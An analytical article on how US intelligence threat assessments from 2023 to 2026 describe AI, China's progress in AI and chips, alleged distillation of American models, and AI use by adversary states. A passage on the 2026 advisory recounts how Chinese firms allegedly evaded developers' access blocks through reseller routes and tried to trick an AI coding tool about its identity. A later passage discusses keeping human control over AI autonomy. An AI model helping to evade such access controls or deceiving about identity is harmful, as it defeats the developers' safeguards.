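The agencies spend months drafting and reviewing the text, so the short interval between ChatGPT's release and the cut-off is a fair excuse for leaving ChatGPT out. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out generative AI altogether, because GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, and in 2022 the public had begun using programs that generate images from text.

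### 2024: AI's "industrial age"

By the next cut-off, 22 January 2024, ChatGPT had been public for almost fourteen months. ODNI now used the term "generative AI" five times. Three mentions concern propaganda or the repression of critics abroad. The other two are in the technology section, where ODNI described generative AI as a way to discover and design new technologies that could make a country more competitive.

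ODNI wrote that advances in AI and new machine-learning models were "moving AI into its industrial age". It didn't explain the phrase, but the wording suggests a change from laboratory invention to large-scale production and use. It expected potentially huge economic effects and listed unintended consequences ranging from widespread deepfakes and misinformation to "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons".

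A model that can write useful programs can also write harmful ones, which explains the warning about computer viruses. Another passage in the same section helps to explain the warning about chemical weapons. Developing a drug takes more than ten years on average, and ODNI noted that machine-learning models can speed up the work by predicting how a compound will behave in the body, so that chemists can skip unpromising candidates. Someone could use similar predictions to look for poisonous compounds, though ODNI didn't make this connection itself.

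These were the most specific dangers of AI described in any edition from 2023 to 2026. But ODNI did not name anyone likely to create such a virus or weapon, and it gave no probability or date, so later events could confirm the warning but could hardly refute it.

The general statement about pace became milder between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 assessment said AI and biotechnology were spreading "faster than" companies and governments could shape norms. The 2024 assessment said the rate of spread made it "challenging" to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics, and it dropped the earlier words about preventing dangerous outcomes. The later wording allows that governments might keep up. This softening is odd after a year of unusually visible progress, although the new list of dangers may have replaced the deleted words.

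The edition's closest thing to a forecast of technical progress is in the foreword, where ODNI wrote that AI and biotechnology were "rapidly advancing" and that combinations of different scientific fields "probably will result in further significant breakthroughs". This forecast is almost impossible to score because ODNI gave no date and did not define a significant breakthrough.

### 2025: a boom in China

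The 2025 edition has more about Chinese generative AI and less about the technology itself. ODNI organised it by actor, with criminals and terrorists first and then four states, and dropped the general section on technology. The passages on AI are in the chapters on China and Russia. The edition also omits the earlier warnings about computer viruses and chemical weapons and the statement that governments were struggling to keep up.

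The "boom" that ODNI reported was in the number of Chinese generative models, which does not indicate their quality. Two sentences later, ODNI judged that the PLA probably planned to use large language models for deception. This is the only reference to large language models in the four editions from 2023 to 2026.

Before the March 2025 cut-off, OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its own in January 2025. ODNI mentioned neither these models nor the technique. Its 2025 edition reported that China had many generative models, but not that the best models had become much better at mathematics and programming.

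### 2026: a separate section and a call for human control

In 2026 ODNI returned to AI as a general subject. It called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" that enables machines to simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. It also defined generative AI for the first time.

ODNI wrote that recent developments in generative AI had "sparked global interest in AI that shows no signs of slowing". The phrase "no signs of slowing" describes the interest, which could stay just as high if technical progress stalled, so the sentence isn't a judgement about how quickly models will improve.

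ODNI then called it "essential" that people keep control of "the machines" and of the uses of AI. It went on to describe AI in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and said these applications need careful human engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

Unlike most of the assessment, these sentences state what people should do. They don't describe a foreign state's aims, standing or use of AI, or forecast anything. The sentence about control stands out because intelligence analysts usually leave recommendations to policymakers, but it doesn't specify who should do what.

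It's also unclear what kind of loss of control ODNI had in mind. It may have meant a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, or a highly capable general-purpose system that pursues its own course despite its developers' efforts to stop it. The remark about "AI autonomy" fits the weapons reading better, because it directly follows a list of military and intelligence applications. The sentence about "the machines" follows a general definition of AI and could cover both. Neither passage gives a probability or reports that any country has lost, or nearly lost, control of a system.

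The National Intelligence Council had already raised this issue in 2021, writing that the level of human involvement in AI decisions would continue to raise ethical concerns. In November 2023, the United States, China and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, an AI safety statement that mentioned unintended problems of control. But the 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments contain no comparable sentence about human control.

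The new section had little effect on the rest of the edition. In that section, ODNI wrote that AI could influence both attack and defence in cyberspace, but the cyber chapter, which covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups, doesn't mention AI. The edition also doesn't mention AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, although companies were already selling them for software work by March 2026.

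### What is missing from the four editions

The table shows what a search of the full texts from 2023 to 2026 turns up.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, by name | Absent | Five mentions | One mention | One mention, with a definition |
| Large language models, by name | Absent | Absent | One mention | Absent |
| Artificial general intelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
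| AI that does AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Named Chinese AI developers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Computing power as a measure of AI progress | Absent; supercomputer counts only | Absent | Absent | Chips named as the basis for training large models, without figures |

The National Intelligence Council defined AGI in 2021, so analysts' unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain its absence from the assessments. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Although the assessments concentrate on the next year, they can include longer forecasts, so their format need not exclude AGI. In 2026, for example, ODNI projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to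 more than 16,000 by 2035.

AI research by AI means using models to write the code, design the experiments and interpret the results that lead to better models. If this works well, each generation of models helps produce the next one sooner, and a country with a small lead might be able to extend it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2026 assessment uses the phrase "AI R&D" to mean research on AI, which depends on advanced chips. ODNI came closest to the subject in 2024, when it called generative AI a means of discovering new technologies, but it didn't apply this idea to AI itself.

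No edition names a Chinese company as an AI developer. ODNI mentioned TikTok in 2024, but as a platform on which a Chinese propaganda arm ran accounts. ODNI evidently had no general rule against naming companies or products, since it named the Russian gas exporter Gazprom in 2023 and the satellite internet service Starlink in 2026. In 2025 it identified China's newest aircraft carrier, a ballistic missile and a rocket launcher by name. It also estimated the missile's range at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, but gave no comparable detail about any Chinese AI model.

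Computing power was available as a yardstick. Researchers commonly describe the scale of a model by the number of calculations that went into training it, and the US government had used this measure itself. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The supercomputer counts from 2023 are a poor substitute. An exascale machine performs 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so it would take

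10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁸ seconds,

or a little over three years, to reach that threshold. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which runs several times faster on suitable hardware, so the real time could be much shorter. Still, a count of a country's supercomputers doesn't show whether any developer can use enough of them together, for long enough, to train a frontier model.

In 2024 and 2025 ODNI described China's 7-nanometre chips as components for cryptocurrency mining and mobile phones, without connecting them to AI models. In 2026 it wrote that advanced chips allow the largest models to train "at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible", but it didn't estimate how many such chips China had or how much computing power Chinese developers had used.

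## How do the agencies explain China's progress?

US officials have credited China's progress in AI to state money, skilled people, data, theft and, more recently, the distillation of American models. They mostly describe chips as holding China back. The public evidence for these explanations is uneven. Chinese researchers have described distillation in their own papers, a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and physical limits account for much of China's difficulty in making chips without the best machines. But officials haven't published any measure of how much each cause contributed to the quality of Chinese models, so the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development rests mainly on their word.

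### Money, people and data

In 2025, ODNI reported state investment of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in priority technologies. It also reported that "some forecasts" put the technology sectors at up to 23 percent of China's economy by 2026, but didn't name the forecasters. Both figures cover far more than AI, and neither measures what the investment achieved.

ODNI has also described state direction as a weakness. The China chapter of its 2023 assessment (reproduced in Erickson (2023), *ODNI's "Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community"*) warned that Beijing's economic policies risked undermining the private sector. It also forecast that a slowing economy would probably begin to force "guns versus butter" choices about technology spending, though mostly "on the margins". *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by USCC, the commission that advises Congress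 on China, also lists the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among the country's problems. If state direction wastes some of the money it supplies, the size of the budget is a poor measure of its effect.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China were more specific in a report of 20 November 2026. They wrote that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Such support would explain the models' low prices better than their quality, and DeepSeek, the best known of the developers, grew out of a private hedge fund.

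The assessments contain even less about people and data. In 2023 and 2025 ODNI mentioned talent mainly as a target of Chinese recruitment abroad, listed alongside espionage and cyber theft. In 2025 it also discussed China's collection of health and genetic data, but in connection with biotechnology. In 2026 ODNI first presented talent and data as Chinese strengths in AI, but it gave no numbers and was explaining how China spreads the use of AI. A country can spread mediocre models widely, so this doesn't explain how Chinese models came close to American ones.

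### Theft

Theft has been part of the official explanation throughout. In 2023, ODNI wrote that Beijing used tools ranging "from public investment to espionage" and that China would keep acquiring foreign knowledge through research partnerships, company purchases, recruitment, economic espionage and cyber theft. The 2025 list is similar but adds "sanctions evasion". Both lists mix legal and illegal methods and cover science and technology as a whole, so they don't show how much theft has contributed to China's progress in AI.

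Directly below the paragraph on AI in its 2025 assessment, ODNI wrote that China had stolen "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America to "leapfrog over technological hurdles". It added that as many as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases as of 2021 involved Chinese entities.

Neither number shows that theft improved Chinese AI. ODNI didn't specify whether any of the stolen material concerned AI, and gigabytes are a poor measure of value. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, while the idea behind a better training method might fit on a page. The 80 percent figure is a share of espionage cases and doesn't measure how much theft contributed to China's progress. It also partly reflects where investigators looked, because the Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to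 find and prosecute such cases.

In October 2021 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that coordinates defences against foreign spying, published a paper on protecting critical and emerging technologies. It named five sectors where the United States had the most to lose: AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and autonomous systems. The centre warned about both China and Russia, and about spying and legal ways of acquiring technology, such as joint ventures and academic partnerships. The paper was meant to warn companies and universities, and it did not estimate what Chinese AI developers had gained.

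In March 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, warned that American AI models could be stolen. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without paying for the research or training, and without the developer's knowledge. However, no edition of the ATA identifies a Chinese model built from stolen weights.

The best-documented theft involved the computing systems behind AI models. The same month, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets. They said he had copied confidential files to a personal account from 2022 onward while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on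 all 14 counts.

The verdict is stronger evidence of theft than anything in the ATA, because defence lawyers could challenge the prosecution's case in open court. It shows that valuable AI secrets left an American company for the benefit of Chinese interests. The jury didn't have to decide whether any Chinese model improved as a result, and the verdict doesn't connect the files to the companies whose models now compete with American ones.

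### Chips: three different accounts

In 2023 ODNI wrote that China was focusing on "lower-capability, commodity chip technology" because of the difficulties export controls caused, and that China could become a "powerhouse" in that segment. China was planning dozens of new factories by 2024, most of them for older technology. ODNI expected China's share of the world's chip-making capacity to rise from 11 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2025.

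*A siege broken?* (2024), from the Polish research institute OSW, independently supports part of this account, describing China's increased investment in older chips as a side effect of American restrictions. But the timing suggests that the controls weren't the only cause. The broadest US controls dated from October 2022, three months before the cut-off for the 2023 assessment, and companies plan chip factories years ahead. Earlier, narrower restrictions may have influenced those plans, and so may strong demand for ordinary chips in cars and appliances.

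A year later ODNI wrote that China was making progress on chips "at the 7-nanometer (nm) level", a fairly advanced generation, using equipment it already had. It forecast trouble with "high-quality, high-volume production of cutting-edge chips" unless China obtained extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. The 2025 edition used similar wording but forecast challenges in making "these chips", meaning the 7-nanometre ones. This is a stronger claim about China's difficulties, since a factory might make 7-nanometre chips reliably and still be unable to make anything more advanced.

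ODNI also reported in 2025 that Chinese researchers were exploring ways to make chips as small as 3 nanometres with older machines. It put China's share of world capacity for older logic chips (28 nanometres and up) at 39.3 percent. That figure isn't comparable with the 18 percent forecast from 2023, which covered all types of chips.

ODNI remarked in 2026 that the American lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. This differs from the 2023 account, in which American policy diverted Chinese effort into less advanced chips. Both effects could occur at once, but it is very hard to test whether American success increases Chinese effort, because China also has domestic reasons to invest.

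### Why extreme ultraviolet light matters

Lithography machines print circuits by shining light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer. How fine the lines can be depends on the light's wavelength:

smallest line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. A value of 0.3 for k is close to the practical limit. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, so in one exposure they can print lines of about

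0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres.

A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, which gives

0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres.

"7-nanometre" is a label for a generation of chips whose finest lines are closer to 20 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print those lines in one exposure, but a DUV machine needs several rounds of printing and etching that must line up almost perfectly. The extra rounds contribute to the two problems that ODNI named. They reduce volume because they take machine time, and they reduce quality because each round is another chance to spoil the wafer.

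The effect is worse for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are much larger. If flaws fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without flaws is roughly e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of flaws per square centimetre. The flaw rates here are invented for illustration.

| Flaws per cm² | Good phone chips (1 cm²) | Good AI chips (8 cm²) |
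|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% |

If the flaw rate doubles, the phone-chip maker loses less than a fifth of its good chips, while the AI-chip maker loses four-fifths. The AI-chip maker's real loss is smaller because it can sell some imperfect chips with the broken parts switched off. Even so, a country could make 7-nanometre phone chips profitably but struggle to make enough chips to train AI models.

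China can't easily buy or copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. California Insider's *China faces critical chokepoint in advanced chipmaking tools* reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of these machines and has faced limits on exports to China since 2019. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, says ASML spent €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology. The report put Chinese firms about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips in August 2024.

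The claim that China's chip-makers suffer without EUV is therefore the best supported of the agencies' claims about causes. The 2025 wording is still open to objection, because the Taiwanese company TSMC mass-produced its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone, which shows that volume production at that level is possible. However, TSMC had unrestricted access to spare parts, servicing and the best supporting equipment, which Chinese factories lack. It is hard for outsiders to learn how well those factories do. *Semiconductors* (2025), by the American technology policy group SCSP, notes that China has treated information on its technical progress as a state secret since the controls of 2022. ODNI may have better figures, but it hasn't published any.

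In 2026, US officials increasingly cited distillation as part of the reason Chinese models had improved so quickly despite a shortage of chips.

### The September 2026 advisory

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so it doesn't have to steal the teacher's weights.

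OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to accuse Chinese firms of distilling American companies' models on a large scale, early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. A day later the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

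On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens", or fragments of text, since at least late 2024 in millions of exchanges with variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

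The agencies also described how the companies got around American developers' blocks on users in China. The companies allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

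The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" has its usual meaning in intelligence reports, they put the chance at 55 to 80 percent. This wording doesn't amount to a claim that Beijing ordered or directed the campaigns.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models that each company targeted and the skills it extracted, but it includes no account records or sample exchanges to support the lists. The American developers hold the records of who used their models, so the agencies probably relied on these developers for at least part of the case. If so, the advisory isn't fully independent of the developers' accusations, and the developers compete with the firms they accused.

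The agencies' dates are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, too late even for the period the agencies gave. These errors suggest that nobody checked the list carefully, though they don't show that the allegation is false.

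The agencies had stronger support for calling DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading. They objected that it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had written that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the model's full cost, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

### How Beijing and the companies replied

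The Chinese government answered within a day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the news agency's questions.

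In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson went further, calling distillation a neutral technique widely used around the world. The spokesperson also said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted. Neither ministry discussed the specific claims. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations against each company or the account of how the requests were routed. As far as was publicly known, the companies had not rebutted the claims either. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to say nothing.

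The ministry had made a more substantial argument earlier, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry pointed to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, implying that Chinese developers had no time to copy. But a short interval doesn't rule out distillation, because developers can collect a model's answers as soon as it is on sale and use them in the last stages of training.

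### How much does distillation explain?

The best public evidence that distillation takes place comes from China. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models.

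These documents show openly described projects, many of them small. They don't confirm the covert campaigns in the advisory or settle how much the best Chinese models benefited from American ones. AsiaOne's sources disagree on that question. A US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

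The agencies based their stronger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even five billion distilled tokens would have been about 0.03 percent of its training data. But the Shanghai project shows that developers consider a few thousand well-chosen examples worth collecting, because they can teach a trained model to reason through a problem step by step. The number of tokens therefore can't settle the claim either way. Training the same model with and without the distilled examples would be a better test, but no official has published one.

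The US official and the people who disagreed may have been answering different questions. Suppose the best American model scores 85 on a test, and a Chinese model scores 80 with distilled examples but would have scored 60 without them. Distillation has closed 20 points of a 25-point gap, so the official can fairly call it the main reason the gap narrowed. But the company's engineers could have reached 60 without distillation, which is most of the final score, so the people close to the developers can fairly call it one factor among several.

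The chairmen's report in November agreed with Washington. In their third finding, the chairmen wrote that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But they drew on the September advisory, so their agreement with it doesn't independently confirm it. They also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, which may have given them better evidence than they could publish. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation of how Chinese models get into American products. The three companies that provided documents, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were customers for such models, so their records are good evidence of why businesses choose Chinese models but poor evidence of how Chinese developers trained them.

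If distillation is the core of China's method, Chinese developers should find it hard to overtake the models they learn from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew this conclusion on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". The Shanghai researchers similarly cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. On this view, China couldn't reach the 2030 goal that ODNI attributes to it through distillation alone.

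The agencies advised American companies to detect and block suspicious accounts, and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive so that they are less useful for training. If the companies manage this and distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen within a few model generations. It may be hard to tell what caused a wider gap, however, because in mid-November Washington also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could have the same effect.

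## What have they said about how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use AI?

Between 2023 and 2026, ODNI linked China to AI in surveillance, propaganda and military research, and Russia to AI in deepfakes and battlefield equipment. It did not describe how Iran or North Korea used AI. Several statements that could be read as reports of use describe research, plans or possibilities.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
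|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Data analysis that "could expand beyond domestic use" | Surveillance; intelligence work; experiments with AI propaganda; military research | Surveillance; AI-made news anchors and profile pictures; probable plans for deception with LLMs | Wide adoption, but no particular use |
| Russia | Nothing | Deepfakes | Deepfakes; anti-drone equipment | Nothing |
| Iran | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
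| North Korea | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Military uses

In 2024 ODNI wrote that the PLA was "researching" AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. Just before that, it described the PLA as "developing and deploying" other new technology that processes information at "machine speed". An army can research something for years before it has a working weapon, so the sentence about AI doesn't show that any Chinese missile used AI in 2024.

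ODNI dropped that sentence in 2025. The military part of that year's China chapter doesn't mention AI, but in the technology part ODNI wrote that the PLA "probably plans" to use LLMs for deception and to "enable attack networks". It didn't explain "attack networks", which could refer to groups of fake accounts or to hacked computers.

The two sentences concern different technologies, fast object recognition for missiles and convincing writing for propaganda, so they don't show that the PLA moved from research to planning operations within a year. The PLA could have been working on both in both years. "Probably" also leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the PLA had no such plan for LLMs.

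In 2026 ODNI said more firmly that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. It didn't name the conflicts or the armies, and the United States uses military AI too, so the statement is poor evidence about any particular adversary. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) dates the Pentagon's use of AI for intelligence analysis to 2017. ODNI's pages on a possible war over Taiwan discuss the PLA's plans and capabilities without mentioning AI.

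ODNI was more definite that Russia was using AI. In 2025 it wrote that Moscow "continues to deploy nascent AI applications on and off the battlefield" and had demonstrated AI-enabled anti-drone equipment in Ukraine, although "nascent" suggests that the tools were at an early stage. ODNI added that this experience would probably sharpen Russian tactics in a future conflict with the United States or NATO, a prediction that can't be checked unless such a conflict occurs. In its 2026 edition, ODNI mentioned autonomous weapons in Ukraine, where both sides were devising new countermeasures within weeks, but didn't specify what Russia's weapons could do.

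### The Pentagon's report of December 2025

The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives a much fuller account of Chinese military AI. The Trump administration has used that name for the Defense Department since September 2025. Congress requires this report every year, as it does the ATA, but the Defense Department produces it, so it doesn't represent the joint judgement of 18 agencies as the ATA does. The report came out just before Christmas and mostly covers 2024.

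The department described AI as central to how the PLA expects to fight. Under the PLA's main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, a network of sensors and command systems would find weak points in how American forces operate and direct Chinese forces against them. AI would help sort the information fast enough for commanders to act on it. But the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, and spent 2024 experimenting with different AI tools.

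The department was also cautious about the equipment Chinese firms displayed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, which included truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft meant to release swarms of drones, and a model of a two-seat fighter that could control accompanying drones. It judged that the advertised AI features were either hopes for the future or modest tools for narrow tasks. Uncrewed systems with supposed AI navigation generally still needed people to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. This judgement deserves some weight because a defence department has little reason to play down a rival's weapons.

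The department went further on language models than any ATA. It wrote that Chinese progress in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading US models. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) put this finding near the top. The wording implies that the United States was still ahead, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. ODNI didn't repeat the finding when it ranked the two countries three months later.

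The department said these models are useful to militaries for writing code for cyber operations, answering questions that help commanders decide, and tailoring propaganda, but it gave no example of the PLA using them in these ways. It also wrote that links between China's civilian and military research, such as conferences, funding programmes and state laboratories, give the PLA an "opportunity" to adopt private companies' breakthroughs, but this does not show that the PLA has adopted any.

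According to the department, limited access to high-performance AI chips held China's AI sector back in 2024, and China was trying to get around the problem in five ways:

- Developers were using better software to get more out of weaker chips, as DeepSeek claimed to have done.
- Companies were stockpiling. DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei had about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.
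- Companies were evading export controls through middlemen. Huawei used shell companies to get about two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC for its Ascend 910B chips.
- China was investing in its own chip factories.
- Government institutions were trying to obtain skilled people and designs, legally and illegally, so that Chinese firms could reverse engineer foreign chips.

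These details are far more specific than anything in the ATA. However, "Hopper" covers both Nvidia's full-strength chips and weaker versions it designed for the Chinese market, so the figure of 50,000 doesn't show how much computing power DeepSeek had or how many of the chips it acquired illegally. Nine months later, the NSA, the FBI and CISA called distillation the core of these companies' work, but the list doesn't include it. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the department was discussing a shortage of hardware.

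### Surveillance and repression

ODNI listed mass surveillance among China's purposes for AI in both 2024 and 2025. Its judgements changed most on people outside China. ODNI said that China's AI "could" spread beyond domestic use, and a year later it forecast that Chinese intelligence officers would try to expand their monitoring and advanced data analysis against political targets abroad. The later claim is firmer, but it is only about what China would attempt, and ODNI gave no case in which AI had helped China to find or threaten a critic overseas.

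ODNI also wrote in 2024 that over the next several years governments were "likely" to use intrusive technologies, including generative AI, for transnational repression (harassing or silencing critics who live abroad). It didn't specify which governments. To show how far such technology had spread, it reported that at least 74 countries had contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023.

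The Department of War said that Chinese leaders see AI and big data as crucial tools for social control, and that China exports its form of digital authoritarianism. In 2026, ODNI didn't connect AI with repression in any country.

### Influence operations

The assessments' clearest examples of AI use involve influence activity. In 2024 ODNI wrote that China was "experimenting with generative AI" in this activity. By 2025 it was describing AI-generated news anchors and fake social media accounts with AI-generated profile pictures. It attributed them to "pro-China online actors", a phrase that doesn't establish whether the Chinese government ran them. It also forecast that Beijing would probably feel emboldened to use covert influence more often as it adopted AI to improve its methods and avoid detection.

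In a passage of its previous China report quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese military researchers had complained of too few staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. Generative AI could help to fill that gap, which gives the PLA a motive to use it. Evidence of this motive from the PLA's own publications makes ODNI's 2025 judgement about the PLA's plans for LLMs more plausible.

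ODNI's 2024 statements about Russia are somewhat inconsistent because they treat one use of AI as a possibility and a similar use as fact. In the Russia chapter, ODNI wrote that influence actors "may use" technologies such as generative AI to reach Western audiences. Fourteen pages later, it wrote that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and was developing the ability to fool experts. ODNI may have meant that Russia was already making deepfakes but not yet aiming them at the West, since it named people in war zones and unstable political environments as some of the most valuable targets.

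In its 2025 assessment, ODNI called Russia's deepfakes "highly-capable" and wrote that Russia was using them to spread misinformation, conduct influence operations and stoke fear. The assessment states these purposes, though Defense One reported that it didn't describe the intent behind the deepfakes. ODNI gave no example of a Russian deepfake and no evidence that one had changed anybody's mind.

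Defense One reported that the 2026 assessment had no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference or disinformation, although both had been prominent in 2024, when officials also raised them at the hearing. The assessment's full text supports this. ODNI didn't mention deepfakes or any hostile use of AI-made video and audio. The word "disinformation" appears once, in a list of Russian methods that also includes sabotage and energy market manipulation, with no reference to AI.

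The omission goes well beyond AI. ODNI's 2025 assessment had separate passages on covert influence by China, Russia and Iran, and described Russian efforts to sway US elections. The 2026 edition has no such passages and doesn't discuss foreign interference in US elections at all. Americans voted in 2026 as well, so the election calendar can't explain the change. Defense One reported it alongside the Trump administration's closure of programmes against misinformation. The omission doesn't show that the foreign activity stopped.

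### Cyber attack

No ATA from 2023 to 2026 reports that a named state used AI to break into a computer network. The closest statement is the unclear remark about the PLA and "attack networks". The Department of War wrote more directly that by 2024 Chinese state-affiliated hackers had used AI to inform their reconnaissance of networks, refine their commands and support social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, for example with a believable email. In all three tasks AI assists a human hacker, and the department didn't claim that AI carried out attacks by itself.

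The department gave no source, but the three tasks it listed closely match categories Microsoft used in February 2024. That month, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had been using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. If the department was drawing on that disclosure, the Chinese hackers in its best example were using an American company's AI.

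### Iran and North Korea

In the four editions from 2023 to 2026, the chapters on Iran and North Korea don't mention AI, and the general sections don't link either country to it by name.

These chapters do cover activities in which AI would be useful. In 2025 ODNI described how an Iranian officer broke into an email account and used it to send deceptive messages to people in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In 2026 it described North Korean IT workers who used false credentials to get jobs. A language model can help write a deceptive email or a convincing job application, but ODNI didn't report that the officer or the workers had used one.

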